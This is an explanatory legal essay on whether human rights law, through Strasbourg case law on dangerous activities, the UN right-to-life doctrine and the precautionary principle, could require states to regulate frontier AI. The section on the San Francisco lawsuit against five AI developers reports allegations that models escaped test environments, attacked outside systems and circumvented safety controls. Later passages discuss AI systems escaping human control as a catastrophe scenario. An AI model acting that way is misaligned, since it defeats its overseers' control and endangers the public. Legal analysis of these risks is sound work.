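# Rights against future harm in European and international courts, and claims that states must regulate frontier AI

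## Suing a state over harm that has not happened

Human rights law restrains governments and also obliges them to protect people from some of the dangers that others create. Courts have begun to apply this duty to protect to harm that lies mostly in the future. In 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld an order, won by the Urgenda Foundation, that the state cut its greenhouse gas emissions faster. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held in the KlimaSeniorinnen case that Switzerland had done too little about climate change. The reasoning in these cases raises the question of whether a person or an association can make a government regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, by arguing that the government's inaction violates their rights.

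A claimant who sues a state for failing to regulate frontier AI would point to catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. People could misuse a model to build a biological weapon or disable the computers that run a power grid, or an AI system could do comparable damage without anyone directing it. The difference may matter legally, because in a case of misuse the state can answer that it already punishes the criminal. When a system acts by itself, there is no criminal to punish, and the state can do little except regulate the developer. Biased hiring software, chatbots that harm troubled users and data centre emissions have each led to legal action, but they are separate matters.

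### Duties to refrain and duties to protect

The European Convention on Human Rights is a 1950 treaty that now binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints under the Convention. The articles that matter most in cases about future harm are Article 2, which protects the right to life, and Article 8, which protects private and family life and the home. For decades, the Court has applied Article 8 to pollution serious enough to damage people's health or their enjoyment of their homes.

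Each article imposes both negative and positive obligations. A negative obligation is a duty on the state not to do the harm itself. For example, police officers may not kill unless it is absolutely necessary, and officials may not search a house without a lawful ground. A positive obligation is a duty to act to protect people, for example by making murder a crime and prosecuting it, or by licensing a chemical plant and sending inspectors. A claim about frontier AI would mostly rest on a positive obligation, because private companies train the models. Such a claim is harder to win because a court can't simply tell the state to stop doing something. There are usually several ways for the state to do more, and judges hesitate to choose among them.

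Lawsuits in the United States show how much more familiar the negative kind of claim is, in which someone objects to what a government has done to them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado over a state law on algorithmic discrimination, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). Anthropic sued the federal government for blacklisting it and invoked the First and Fifth Amendments, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic is suing the US government for blacklisting it*. American constitutional law offers little to a person who complains that a government failed to protect them. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the constitution's due process clause does not, in general, oblige a state to protect people from private violence. This is a large part of why a claimant would look to European and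 international precedents.

### From a national court to Strasbourg, and the other courts

A claimant under the Convention must first sue in the national courts, which apply the Convention either directly, as in the Netherlands, or through a domestic statute, as in the United Kingdom. After using up the remedies there, the claimant may apply to the European Court in Strasbourg within four months of the final national decision. Applicants must claim to be victims of the violation themselves, because the Court does not hear an *actio popularis*, a complaint brought on behalf of the public at large. If the judges find a violation, they say so and may award money. The state must comply with the judgment but largely chooses how, and the Committee of Ministers, a body of government representatives, supervises its compliance.

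A state that loses in its own courts cannot take the case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is why Urgenda's case ended in the Dutch Supreme Court. National courts may therefore be more useful to someone who wants a government to take a specific action, since they can often order measures that the European Court would leave to the state to choose.

Other courts have shaped the law on future harm as well, and they differ a good deal in who may go to them.

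| Court | Who may bring a matter | Whom the outcome binds |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights (Strasbourg) | People, groups and non-governmental organisations that claim to be victims; one member state against another | The state that lost the case |
| National constitutional courts | Rules vary; in Germany, anyone who claims that public authority has violated their basic rights | In Germany, all public authorities, parliament included |
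| Inter-American Court of Human Rights (San José) | In disputes, states and the Inter-American Commission, which receives petitions from individuals; for advisory opinions, states and organs of the Organization of American States | In disputes, the state concerned, if it has accepted the court's jurisdiction; an advisory opinion is authoritative but does not bind as a judgment does |
| International Court of Justice (The Hague) | In disputes, states only; for advisory opinions, the UN General Assembly, the Security Council and other authorised UN bodies | In disputes, the states that are parties; an advisory opinion is authoritative but does not bind as a judgment does |

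An ordinary claimant cannot put a question to either of the last two courts, but can sometimes submit arguments on a question someone else has asked. When Colombia and Chile asked the Inter-American Court in January 2023 for an opinion on the climate emergency, the environmental law charity ClientEarth submitted an amicus brief (a legal argument from someone who is not a party), ClientEarth's *Amicus Curiae*. National judges may then draw on the court's opinion.

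Claimants mostly cannot use these courts against the United States, where several of the leading AI developers have their headquarters, because it is not a party to the European Convention and has never ratified the American one. The remaining option is a petition to the Inter-American Commission, which young American climate activists have filed over their government's support for fossil fuels. In e-mc2.gr's *US is violating human rights laws by backing fossil fuels*, Michael Gerrard, an environmental law expert at Columbia University, gave a sober view of their prospects. He said that the commission once took five years to review a pollution complaint from Louisiana, and that American officials would have no obligation to follow its recommendations.

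### What people have filed so far

*Climate change litigation*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, sorts climate cases into constitutional, administrative, private-law, consumer-protection and human rights claims. The suits that try to restrain frontier AI have so far mostly been private-law and consumer-protection claims, and their defendants are companies.

The most sweeping of these lawsuits was filed on 12 November 2026, when four American nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI division of SpaceX, in the Superior Court in San Francisco. They want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model (Athrappully 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). They also want an order against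 launching programs designed to improve themselves autonomously, according to *Организации съдят пет AI гиганта с искане да спрат развитието на технологията*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa that draws on Politico.

The nonprofits are suing under Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, the state's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Plaintiffs using the statute usually identify another law or public policy and argue that a business practice violates it. According to Athrappully, the nonprofits invoke policies of promoting the safe development of frontier AI, keeping businesses from creating a public nuisance, and protecting computer systems from unauthorised access. A public nuisance is a common-law wrong that injures the health or comfort of a whole community. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI,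 Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the plaintiffs rely both on past incidents, in which models escaped test environments and attacked outside systems, and on future harm. In their statement, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, they maintain that Californian law lets them seek a freeze now, without waiting for a mass casualty event.

The nonprofits must still show a loss of their own, because since 2004 this statute has required private plaintiffs to show lost money or property. They say that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threats from the companies' models, as Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports. The California Supreme Court gave this argument some support in 2023, when it accepted in the California Medical Association's case against the insurer Aetna that staff time spent countering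 a business practice can count as such a loss. It is uncertain whether that reasoning extends to a danger of this size. The commentator Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence that AI systems have circumvented safety controls credible but calls the claims about existential threats speculative.

The case does not depend on what a government owes anyone. If the nonprofits won everything, five companies would have to stop, but California and the United States would remain free to legislate or not. If they lost, the reason might be that they lacked standing or that training a model is not a nuisance, and neither finding would help a judge in Strasbourg or Karlsruhe decide a question about positive obligations. The plaintiffs treat existing state policy as support for their case, and 24 Chasa reports that they cite SB 53,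 a Californian law on catastrophic AI risk. A person suing a state would instead have to argue that its law falls short.

In other American cases, states are the plaintiffs. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under its consumer-protection statute. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Florida asked the judge to stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails. The motion was still pending in November. According to the Hindustan Times, eight more states sued OpenAI in October, seeking financial penalties and an order against developing self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values. These requests come close to regulation by injunction. They show that officials can ask a court to restrain AI development, but not whether anyone could compel an unwilling official to act.

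The second filing that might look like a precedent uses the language of human rights, but it concerns OpenAI's carbon dioxide emissions. ClientEarth and the European nonprofit Leitmotiv submitted the complaint to the Special Procedures of the UN Human Rights Council, who are independent experts on particular rights and countries. Infobae's *Dos organizaciones denunciaron a OpenAI ante la ONU por las emisiones* (2026) gives the date as 3 December 2026. Leitmotiv estimates that OpenAI's activity could add about 116 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent between 2026 and 2030, more than Norway and Ireland together emit in a year. This modelled figure assumes that the company's computing capacity grows from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 30 gigawatts in 2030. According to Business Standard, OpenAI responded that it works with partners who prioritize clean energy.

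The experts can send OpenAI a letter of allegation with questions. Any guidance they give will not be legally binding, but it can still be useful. ClientEarth complained to the same experts about the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2021, and the International Bar Association's *The UN versus Big Oil* describes the two-year procedure that led them to publish a letter of concern. Infobae notes that lawyers later cited the warning in litigation against the Dutch bank ING. But the complaint about OpenAI addresses a company's responsibility, and the harm it describes is climate change, for which the law on future harm already exists. Most of the complaint depends on emissions from powering OpenAI's models, which do not affect the danger of a catastrophe.

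Three English-language news searches on 4 December 2026 found no suit against a state for violating rights by failing to regulate frontier AI. Such searches can miss cases that only local newspapers covered or that nobody reported. The nearest match was a self-published appeal, The Wise Wolf's *We Are Running Out of Time to Stop Artificial Intelligence*, whose author claims to have petitioned the US Supreme Court to "enact" AI laws, which no court can do.

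### What a claim against a state would have to establish

A claimant bringing the first case to make a state regulate frontier AI would need a risk that triggers a legal duty, standing to sue, a state responsible for the risk, a breach of that duty, and an order that a court can make and a government can carry out. Climate claimants have had to meet the same requirements, some of which are harder to meet for AI.

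When a state is accused of failing to protect someone's life from other people, the European Court of Human Rights usually asks whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of a particular person. An AI catastrophe would threaten everyone rather than a particular person, and experts disagree widely about how likely one is. Climate claimants, by contrast, could rely on scientific reports whose summaries governments had approved line by line.

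A danger that everybody shares is also hard to bring before the Strasbourg court, because an individual must show victim status, meaning that the alleged violation affects him or her personally. An association would need separate standing to sue for affected people without being a victim itself. Diverted budgets may give the San Francisco plaintiffs standing, but they would not help in Strasbourg, since an organisation's extra costs do not violate anyone's right to life.

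A claimant must also choose which state to sue. Under Article 1 of the Convention, a government owes its duties to people within its jurisdiction, which normally means on its territory. A resident of Utrecht could sue the Netherlands, but the Netherlands could reply that the models come from California and that Dutch rules would hardly change the danger. The United States is best placed to reduce the risk at its source, but the European Court cannot hear claims against it.

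To prove a breach, the claimant must show that the state did less than its duty requires. It is not enough to show that a better law was possible. The European Court of Human Rights gives states some room to decide how they meet their obligations, called the margin of appreciation, and a government that has passed any AI statute will argue that the statute falls within that margin.

The most difficult part of such a case may be deciding what the court should order. Dutch judges could order the state to cut emissions by a set percentage before a set date, and anyone could check whether it had. AI safety has no agreed numerical target. If a court simply ordered the state to regulate frontier AI, a judge could not tell whether the government had obeyed. An order that set licensing terms or limits on capability would look like legislation.

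OpenAI has already used a version of this objection. In 2025, after two years of unsuccessful work with state legislators on AI safety bills, a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to bar ChatGPT from the state until the company could demonstrate adequate safety measures. According to the plaintiff's account in Today Headline, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, OpenAI replied that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. A government defending its own inaction could make that argument with more authority than a company can.

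## The duty to regulate dangerous activities and the argument that it covers AI

The European Court of Human Rights has derived two protective duties from the right to life in Article 2 of the Convention. The authorities must step in when they learn that a particular person's life is in danger, and the state must regulate activities that could kill anyone nearby, such as running a chemical plant or a reservoir. Nobody can name the future victims of an AI catastrophe, so a claimant would rely mainly on the duty to regulate. Most applicants who have won under this duty had already lived through a disaster or had lived for years near a known source of pollution.

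### The Osman test

The duty to step in comes from *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). A London teacher became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and the police knew of months of worrying behaviour before the teacher shot Ahmet and killed his father in 1988. The Court held that authorities who know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to a particular person's life must take the reasonable steps open to them. It also warned against placing an impossible or disproportionate burden on the police. The Osman family lost because nothing the police knew at the time pointed clearly enough to a killing.

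The Court has since dropped the requirement of an identified victim in some cases. *Kotilainen v Finland* (2020) concerned a student who shot ten people dead at a college in Kauhajoki. The police had interviewed him the day before about material he had put online, and let him keep his licensed pistol. The Court accepted that the police could not have known of a real and immediate risk to anyone in particular. It still found a breach, because firearms are so dangerous that the police had a special duty of diligence and should have taken the gun away.

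A claimant who feared that someone would misuse an AI model could cite the Finnish case, because the danger there lay in who had access to a weapon rather than in a threat to a known target. But Finland already licensed guns, and the step its police failed to take was seizing one man's pistol. A government with no AI licensing system and no suspect would have to do much more.

### An explosion at a rubbish tip

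The European Court of Human Rights stated the duty to regulate most fully in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). From the early 1970s, several districts of Istanbul dumped household waste on a slope at Ümraniye. The nearest built-up area was then about 3.5 kilometres away, but people later built a slum without permits that came within fifty metres of the waste. In 1991 the Ümraniye district council, which was planning to sue the other councils that used the tip, asked a court to appoint experts to inspect it. The experts reported on 7 May that decomposing waste produces methane, which can explode when it mixes with air, that the tip had no means of preventing an explosion, and that the neighbouring houses were in danger.

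The four councils received the report within three weeks. Three of them asked the court to set it aside, complaining that the experts had worked without their knowledge, but did not pursue the request. The prime minister's environment office urged the local authorities to fix the problems. In August 1992 the mayor of Ümraniye applied to have the tip closed, but Istanbul City Council opposed him, citing its plans for modern sites due for completion in 1993. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded. Refuse slid onto some ten homes and killed thirty-nine people, nine of them relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız.

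The case reached the Grand Chamber, the panel of seventeen judges that hears the Court's most important cases. The judges first held that Article 2 applied, because the duty to protect life covers any activity, public or private, that may endanger life. They held that the duty applies with particular force to industrial activities that are dangerous by nature, including the operation of waste tips.

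They then described what a state must do about such activities, and the Court has repeated that description ever since. The state's rules must govern "the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity", and must compel everyone involved to take practical measures to protect people from its inherent risks. The public must also be able to find out about the danger.

The judges then found that the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk. The risk of an explosion had existed well before the experts described it, and it could only grow while the tip kept operating in the same way. The explosion came almost two years after the warning, so a risk can be immediate in the Court's sense without being about to materialise.

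Turkey argued that slum clearance was a difficult social problem and that the residents had built their homes illegally. The Court answered that the authorities had tolerated the settlement for years and had taxed its residents. It added that a system for extracting the gas could have been effective without straining the state's resources. The Court found a further breach in the criminal proceedings that followed, because the courts gave two mayors only small suspended fines for neglecting their duties and never dealt with their responsibility for the deaths.

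A claimant could argue that much of this also applies to AI, because experts have warned governments about a privately run activity and the governments have let it continue. However, nobody in the Turkish case disputed that methane explodes or that pipes can draw it off, whereas experts disagree about whether the danger from AI exists, and there is no agreed way to prevent it.

### How much harm the Court has needed

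Three later cases tested the duty on less stark facts than those in Istanbul. *Budayeva v Russia* (2008) concerned mudslides that killed at least eight people in the town of Tyrnauz in the Caucasus. Officials knew that an earlier slide had damaged the dam protecting the town, but they neither repaired it nor set up a warning system. The Court found a breach of Article 2 even though the mudslides were natural. It added that states have more leeway in responding to natural events than in regulating dangerous human activities, a distinction that would help someone suing over AI.

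In *Kolyadenko v Russia* (2012), the managers of a reservoir near Vladivostok released a large volume of water during heavy rain. The water flooded homes downstream because the authorities had let the river channel become clogged. The applicants survived, but the Court still found a breach of their right to life. A claimant can therefore establish a breach without a death, although these applicants had come close to dying.

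The applicants in *Tătar v Romania* (2009) were a father and son who lived near a gold mine in Baia Mare, where a dam had burst in 2000 and spilled water containing cyanide. They couldn't prove that cyanide had made the son's asthma worse, but the Court still found a breach of Article 8 because Romania had not properly assessed the mine's risks or informed the people living nearby. The Court invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm.

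The Court has applied Article 8 to more distant harm than Article 2. In *Taşkın v Turkey* (2004), about another gold mine, it applied Article 8 to pollution that might not appear for twenty to fifty years, as Cornerstone Barristers' *Deep Dive* (2024) notes. Turkey's highest administrative court had already found the mine too dangerous and annulled its permit, but the authorities disregarded the ruling. The judges in Strasbourg therefore did not have to decide for themselves how dangerous the mine was. A person suing over AI would be in a far stronger position with a similar finding from a national court.

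*Vilnes v Norway* (2013), a less famous judgment, may come closest to the way AI companies work. The applicants were divers who had worked for the North Sea oil industry and later fell ill. Scientists at the time disagreed about whether diving caused lasting damage. The companies used their own decompression tables, which set how slowly a diver must return to normal pressure, and treated them as business secrets. The Court found that Norway had breached Article 8 by not ensuring that the divers received the information they needed to judge the risk. Governments likewise depend on AI developers for much of what they know about the most capable models, and *Vilnes* suggests that a state should not simply leave that information with the companies.

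### Waste, cancer and proof in the Land of Fires

The most useful judgment for a claimant seeking AI regulation is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). For decades, criminal groups, businesses and ordinary residents illegally dumped, buried and burned waste near Naples and Caserta. The affected area, known as the Terra dei Fuochi (Land of Fires), covers ninety municipalities with about 2.9 million inhabitants. In 1996 a parliamentary commission reported that the authorities had known about the dumping since at least 1988. In 1997 an informer from one of the criminal groups told parliament that hazardous waste was being systematically buried, but his testimony remained a state secret until 2013. Studies from 2004 onwards found raised cancer mortality in parts of the area.

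The judges unanimously found a breach of the right to life (Article 2), as Verfassungsblog's *A New Step in the Greening of the Right to Life* (2025) reports. Francis Taylor Building's *Putting Out Fires* (2025) calls this the Court's first finding of an Article 2 breach in an environmental pollution case. Blackstone Chambers, another set of London barristers, describes it only as one of the first.

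Before reaching that conclusion, the Court held that, even when an activity is dangerous by its very nature, Article 2 applies only if there is a "real and imminent" risk to life. A real risk is a serious and genuine threat whose existence can be sufficiently ascertained. Imminence has elements of physical closeness and closeness in time. The Court added that it might be unable to devise a general rule, because so much depends on the circumstances. The wording resembles the Osman test, and it weakens the argument that the doctrine on dangerous activities removes the need to show how near the danger is.

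The European Court of Human Rights, however, applied the threshold generously to the facts. Italy did not appear to dispute that dioxins, heavy metals and the other substances in the waste were dangerous, but argued that no one had scientifically proved that the pollution had caused any particular applicant's illness. According to the Registry's summary of *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the judges considered it neither necessary nor appropriate to demand such proof. They found the risk imminent because the applicants had lived for a considerable time in municipalities that the state had listed as affected, and because the pollution was continuing.

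The judges similarly held that the authorities could not escape their duty by pointing out that nobody knew precisely how the pollution had affected a given person's health. The general risk had long been known, and the judges reasoned "in line with a precautionary approach". Investigating and assessing the risk was one of the most important parts of the duty. If uncertainty removed the duty, a state could avoid acting by failing to investigate.

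The Court then described what Italy should have done:

- identify the polluted areas and the nature of the contamination, and manage the risks;
- investigate the effects on residents' health;
- combat the illegal dumping and burning;
- give residents timely information so that they could judge the danger to themselves.

Italy could choose its methods, but it had to act promptly and in a coordinated way, and it did neither. It introduced its main law on the emergency in December 2013, almost two decades after learning the essential facts, and the law covered only farmland and irrigation water. Of the seven prosecutions the government cited, the European Court of Human Rights accepted three as evidence of effective enforcement. The Court gave Italy two years from when the judgment became final to draw up a comprehensive strategy and set up an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information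 platform.

The judges rejected the complaints of the five associations that had joined the case. They held that only human beings can suffer damage to their health from pollution, and that the more generous rules on associations in KlimaSeniorinnen apply only to climate change. They also rejected the complaints of individuals who had not shown that they or their relatives had lived in a listed municipality.

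Scientific uncertainty may still protect a state against a claim about AI. In the Italian case, the Court relaxed the proof of individual causation (whether a substance harmed a particular person) because general causation (whether it can harm people at all) was well established and Italy had not contested it. With catastrophic AI risk, the argument is mostly about general causation, since experts disagree about whether AI systems could escape human control and kill on a large scale. A claimant would therefore be asking the Court to apply its precautionary approach to general causation, which it has so far treated as settled from the outset.

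The argument is somewhat easier to make for AI misuse, because pathogens and power grid failures are known to kill people. A court would still have to decide how much a given model adds to that danger.

The judgment does help claims about AI in another respect, because the dumping took place outside any legal framework, whereas the Court usually deals with dangerous activities that a state has licensed and then supervised badly. The judges did not accept the absence of regulation as an excuse, so a government could hardly reply to a claim about AI that it had never regulated the activity.

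### Reasonably foreseeable threats

Outside Europe, a claimant could use the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty whose Article 6 protects the right to life. The Human Rights Committee, made up of eighteen independent experts, monitors how states apply the treaty. It can consider complaints from individuals against states that have accepted this procedure, but its conclusions are not binding in the way a court's judgment is. The Committee also publishes general comments, which explain how it interprets the treaty.

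In General Comment 36, published in 2019, the UN Human Rights Committee takes a broader view of the right to life than the European Court does. States must exercise due diligence, or make appropriate efforts, to protect people from "reasonably foreseeable threats" that can result in loss of life. They can breach this duty even if nobody dies. The standard doesn't include the word "immediate", so a person relying on it would seem to have less to prove. The Committee also wants states to take a precautionary approach, though it mentions this in connection with the environment.

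General Comment 36 addresses one form of AI, autonomous weapons. The Committee considers that states should not develop and put into operation autonomous weapons that lack human judgment unless it has been established that their use complies with the right to life. Anyone who wants to build such a weapon therefore bears the burden of proof. However, the passage concerns weapons built to kill, and the Committee has not extended it to the general-purpose models that private companies train.

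The Committee has been stricter with individual complaints about future harm than its general comment might suggest. Ioane Teitiota challenged New Zealand's decision to send him back to Kiribati, a low-lying Pacific state, despite the rising sea. In its decision, published in 2020, the Committee accepted in principle that a state must not return someone to a place where climate change creates a real risk of irreparable harm to life. But it found no breach of Teitiota's right to life. It reasoned that Kiribati might become uninhabitable in ten to fifteen years, but that in that time the country could, with international help, protect its people and relocate them where necessary.

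A group of Torres Strait Islanders did better in *Billy v Australia* (2022). They complained that Australia had failed to protect their islands with measures such as adequate sea walls. The Committee found breaches of their rights to their homes and family life and to their culture as a minority. A majority rejected the claim under the right to life, again citing the ten to fifteen years in which the state could still take protective measures. Cornerstone Barristers nonetheless presents the case as establishing that climate change can threaten the right to life and trigger a state's preventive duties.

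The Committee therefore found no breach of the right to life in either case. Its reasoning still leaves room for a claim about AI. The Committee relied on the sea rising slowly enough for a government to build walls or move people. If an AI system escaped human control, there might be no such interval, so a claimant could argue that the state must act before the danger becomes visible. That argument would succeed only if the Committee accepted that such an escape was reasonably foreseeable.

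### The precautionary argument for regulating AI

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, is the most developed attempt to apply this law to AI. It argues that precaution is a general principle of international law and shapes what the right to life requires of states. AI may pose a grave threat to human life, though nobody knows how likely that threat is, so the paper concludes that states must regulate AI to reduce it.

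Druzin and colleagues take their definition of precaution from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's 1992 environmental conference. Under it, states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Treaties on the climate, the oceans and biodiversity contain similar language, and Druzin and colleagues show that the idea has spread to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. They also argue that precaution was always meant to protect human beings, since the Rio Declaration places people at the centre of its concerns.

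International courts have been more hesitant. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states. In 1998 the appellate body of the World Trade Organization found that, at least outside environmental law, the precautionary principle still lacked an authoritative formulation. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that in general international law the principle applied only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues cite all three sources in their footnotes, but their first premise is still disputed and is not an established rule.

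Even scholars who accept the precautionary principle disagree about whether it merely permits a state to regulate (the weak reading) or obliges it to (the strong reading). Governments have relied on the weak reading to defend bans on hazardous products against challenges by trading partners. A claimant arguing that a state must regulate AI needs the strong reading. The best support for it is the Seabed Disputes Chamber's 2011 advisory opinion, which tied precaution to due diligence. Under that opinion, a state that sponsors deep seabed mining must take precautions wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the scientific evidence is insufficient.

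Druzin and colleagues also suggest a more radical version, in which developers would have to prove that their systems are safe before selling them. They concede that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice refused to apply it in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills.

A claimant in Strasbourg might not need the first premise, about the status of precaution in international law generally, because the European Court has already used precaution when interpreting the Convention in *Tătar* and the Land of Fires case. Those cases make the second premise, that precaution shapes the right to life, considerably stronger than the first. Druzin and colleagues support the second premise with the dangerous activities cases and General Comment 36, and they dismiss the Osman test as too restrictive for grave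 but uncertain risks.

They overstate how settled the case law is. They write that a duty indisputably exists for dangerous activities whose threat to life has yet to materialise, and cite *Öneryıldız* and *Kolyadenko*, but in both cases the threat had materialised before anyone went to court. They also cite *Billy* as evidence that the Committee considers threats ten or fifteen years away. The Committee did consider them, but treated the delay as a reason to find no breach of the right to life. In the Land of Fires case, the European Court required a real and imminent risk even though the activity was inherently dangerous. Neighbours of a Swiss nuclear plant lost in *Balmer-Schafroth* (1997) when they complained about a danger that had not materialised.

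For the third premise, Druzin and colleagues rely on surveys and public statements in which AI researchers express alarm. They distinguish risks that scientists agree exist, risks that scientists accept as possible but can't quantify, and threats whose existence scientists dispute, and they place the existential threat from AI in the last group. Such uncertainty fits the precautionary principle, which exists to deal with it, much better than it fits the European Court's requirement of a sufficiently ascertainable risk. The more a claimant stresses the uncertainty to invoke the principle, the harder it becomes to show the Court that the risk is real.

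Even if a court accepted all three premises, the resulting duty would be loosely defined. The Court's formula fits AI well, since a state could license the training of the most capable models, set conditions for their release, require companies to secure them against theft, and send in inspectors. Druzin and colleagues quote the formula but leave the specific forms of regulation to others. A government could also invoke its margin of appreciation. Their article describes legislation up to early 2025, when they could still write that no regulation anywhere addressed the existential threat. That statement is out of date because California has since enacted SB 53.

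They also point out that the European Court has applied Article 2 to mudslides, so a threat does not have to come from a human being, and a state could not escape its duty by arguing that an AI system had acted by itself. They argue that developers who continue with a system they know to be gravely risky should bear heightened responsibility, and that the state, if still functioning after an attack, would have to investigate and prosecute. *Öneryıldız* supports the duty to investigate and prosecute, since the Court there condemned Turkey's weak criminal proceedings as well as its failure to prevent the explosion, but this duty would arise only after people had been harmed.

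### The same duty for the United States

The reasoning can also be applied to the United States, which ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992. The Committee reads the treaty as requiring a state to protect life against private companies based on its territory, and to take account of people abroad when the effect on them is direct and reasonably foreseeable. If an AI catastrophe is foreseeable, the United States would owe both Americans and people in other countries a duty to regulate its AI developers.

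A claimant could quote the government itself to show that the danger was foreseeable. In the 2023 update of its strategic plan for AI research, the White House listed among the long-term risks the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas. This could serve the same purpose as the experts' report in the Istanbul case, since a government can hardly deny knowing about a risk that it has described in its own plan. But the plan did not indicate how likely the risk was, and it gave officials much less guidance on what to fix than the Turkish experts' report, which had identified a specific fault at a specific site.

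The larger difficulty is that hardly anyone could bring the claim. The United States has not accepted the Covenant's procedure for individual complaints. It has accepted the procedure for complaints from other states, but no state is known to have used it, and the Committee could only make recommendations. Nobody can enforce the Covenant's substantive articles directly in American courts either, because the Senate declared them not self-executing when it approved the Covenant. The US government also rejects the Committee's view that US duties under the Covenant extend to people abroad and to the conduct of private companies.

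Only political pressure remains. A finding that the United States had violated the right to life by neglecting AI risk would be embarrassing, and other governments or American legislators might use it. It could also backfire by making AI regulation look imposed by foreigners.

### The cost of precaution

Critics of the precautionary argument say it counts the dangers of AI but ignores the benefits. In his 2022 essay *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*, the legal scholar John McGinnis sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk at present. He argues that the benefits of continued progress are certain and substantial, whereas there is no consensus that an existential risk exists, and that regulators should wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think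 tank, warned in 2019 that precautionary policies would slow innovation and discourage people from adopting AI, which would hold back economic growth and social progress.

These critics draw on the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing. Almost every course of action carries some risk, including regulating and not regulating, so a principle that forbids risky choices forbids almost all of them. If better AI models would lead to new medicines, slowing their development would also cause deaths. UNESCO has encouraged states to use AI to protect the right to life, for instance by limiting outbreaks of disease.

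Druzin and colleagues reply that the critics overlook part of Sunstein's argument. In the same book, he accepts a precautionary principle, which he calls the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. In such cases, he thinks a large margin of safety makes sense and regulators need less evidence that the harm is likely. He asks them to choose the cheapest effective measure, which is much easier to meet than a requirement to prove that the benefits of regulation exceed its costs. The Rio Declaration likewise refers to cost-effective measures and does not require a full weighing of costs and benefits.

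The reply is a fair reading of Sunstein, and it refutes the claim that precaution is always irrational. It is less useful to someone suing a government, because Sunstein is advising regulators on what is sensible, and a state can ignore sensible advice without violating anyone's rights. His exception also applies only when the probability is unknowable. Many AI researchers offer estimates, and although these differ enormously, a government could choose the low ones and carry out an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

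The Strasbourg court would consider the costs of regulation under its rule that a state need not bear an impossible or disproportionate burden. Turkey lost partly because it could have afforded to extract the gas. A European government could argue that halting the development of frontier AI, or keeping the best models off its market, would be a burden out of proportion to an unproven risk. It would be harder to refuse modest measures, such as requiring developers to report serious incidents and safety test results, and employing people who can check them.

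Such measures would also answer McGinnis's strongest point, that regulators know too little to act well. In the Land of Fires case, the Court treated investigating the danger as a central part of the duty to protect life. A government would find it hard to defend waiting for better evidence if it had made no effort to collect any.

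## Nuclear plants and the CERN collider in court

Neighbours of nuclear reactors and opponents of the particle collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, sued over disasters that had not happened, unlike most successful applicants in pollution cases. Someone suing over catastrophic AI risk would be in much the same position. None of the nuclear or CERN claimants persuaded a rights court to intervene, but part of the German courts' reasoning would help a claimant with better evidence.

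### Two Swiss reactors

In November 1990 the company that ran the Mühleberg nuclear power station, near Berne, asked the Swiss government to extend its operating licence indefinitely. The government received more than 28,000 objections, three-quarters of them from Germany and Austria. Ten objectors who lived within five kilometres of the plant submitted several expert opinions and argued that serious, irreparable construction defects made an accident more likely than usual. In 1992 the government dismissed the objections and licensed the plant for ten more years, and Swiss law allowed no appeal to a court.

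The residents therefore complained in Strasbourg about procedure. They wanted a Swiss court to examine whether the Mühleberg plant was safe, and they relied on Article 6 of the Convention, which entitles people to a court hearing when the outcome of a dispute decides their civil rights. They did not ask the Strasbourg judges to close the plant or to find that Switzerland had failed to protect their lives.

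In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the residents counted as victims, that Swiss law protected their physical integrity, and that the dispute was genuine and serious. But it held by twelve votes to eight that Article 6 did not apply. The majority found that the residents had tried to prove technical faults but had not shown that they themselves faced a danger that was serious, specific and, above all, imminent. Without such proof, the benefit of any safety measure remained hypothetical, and the link between the licence and the residents' rights was too remote.

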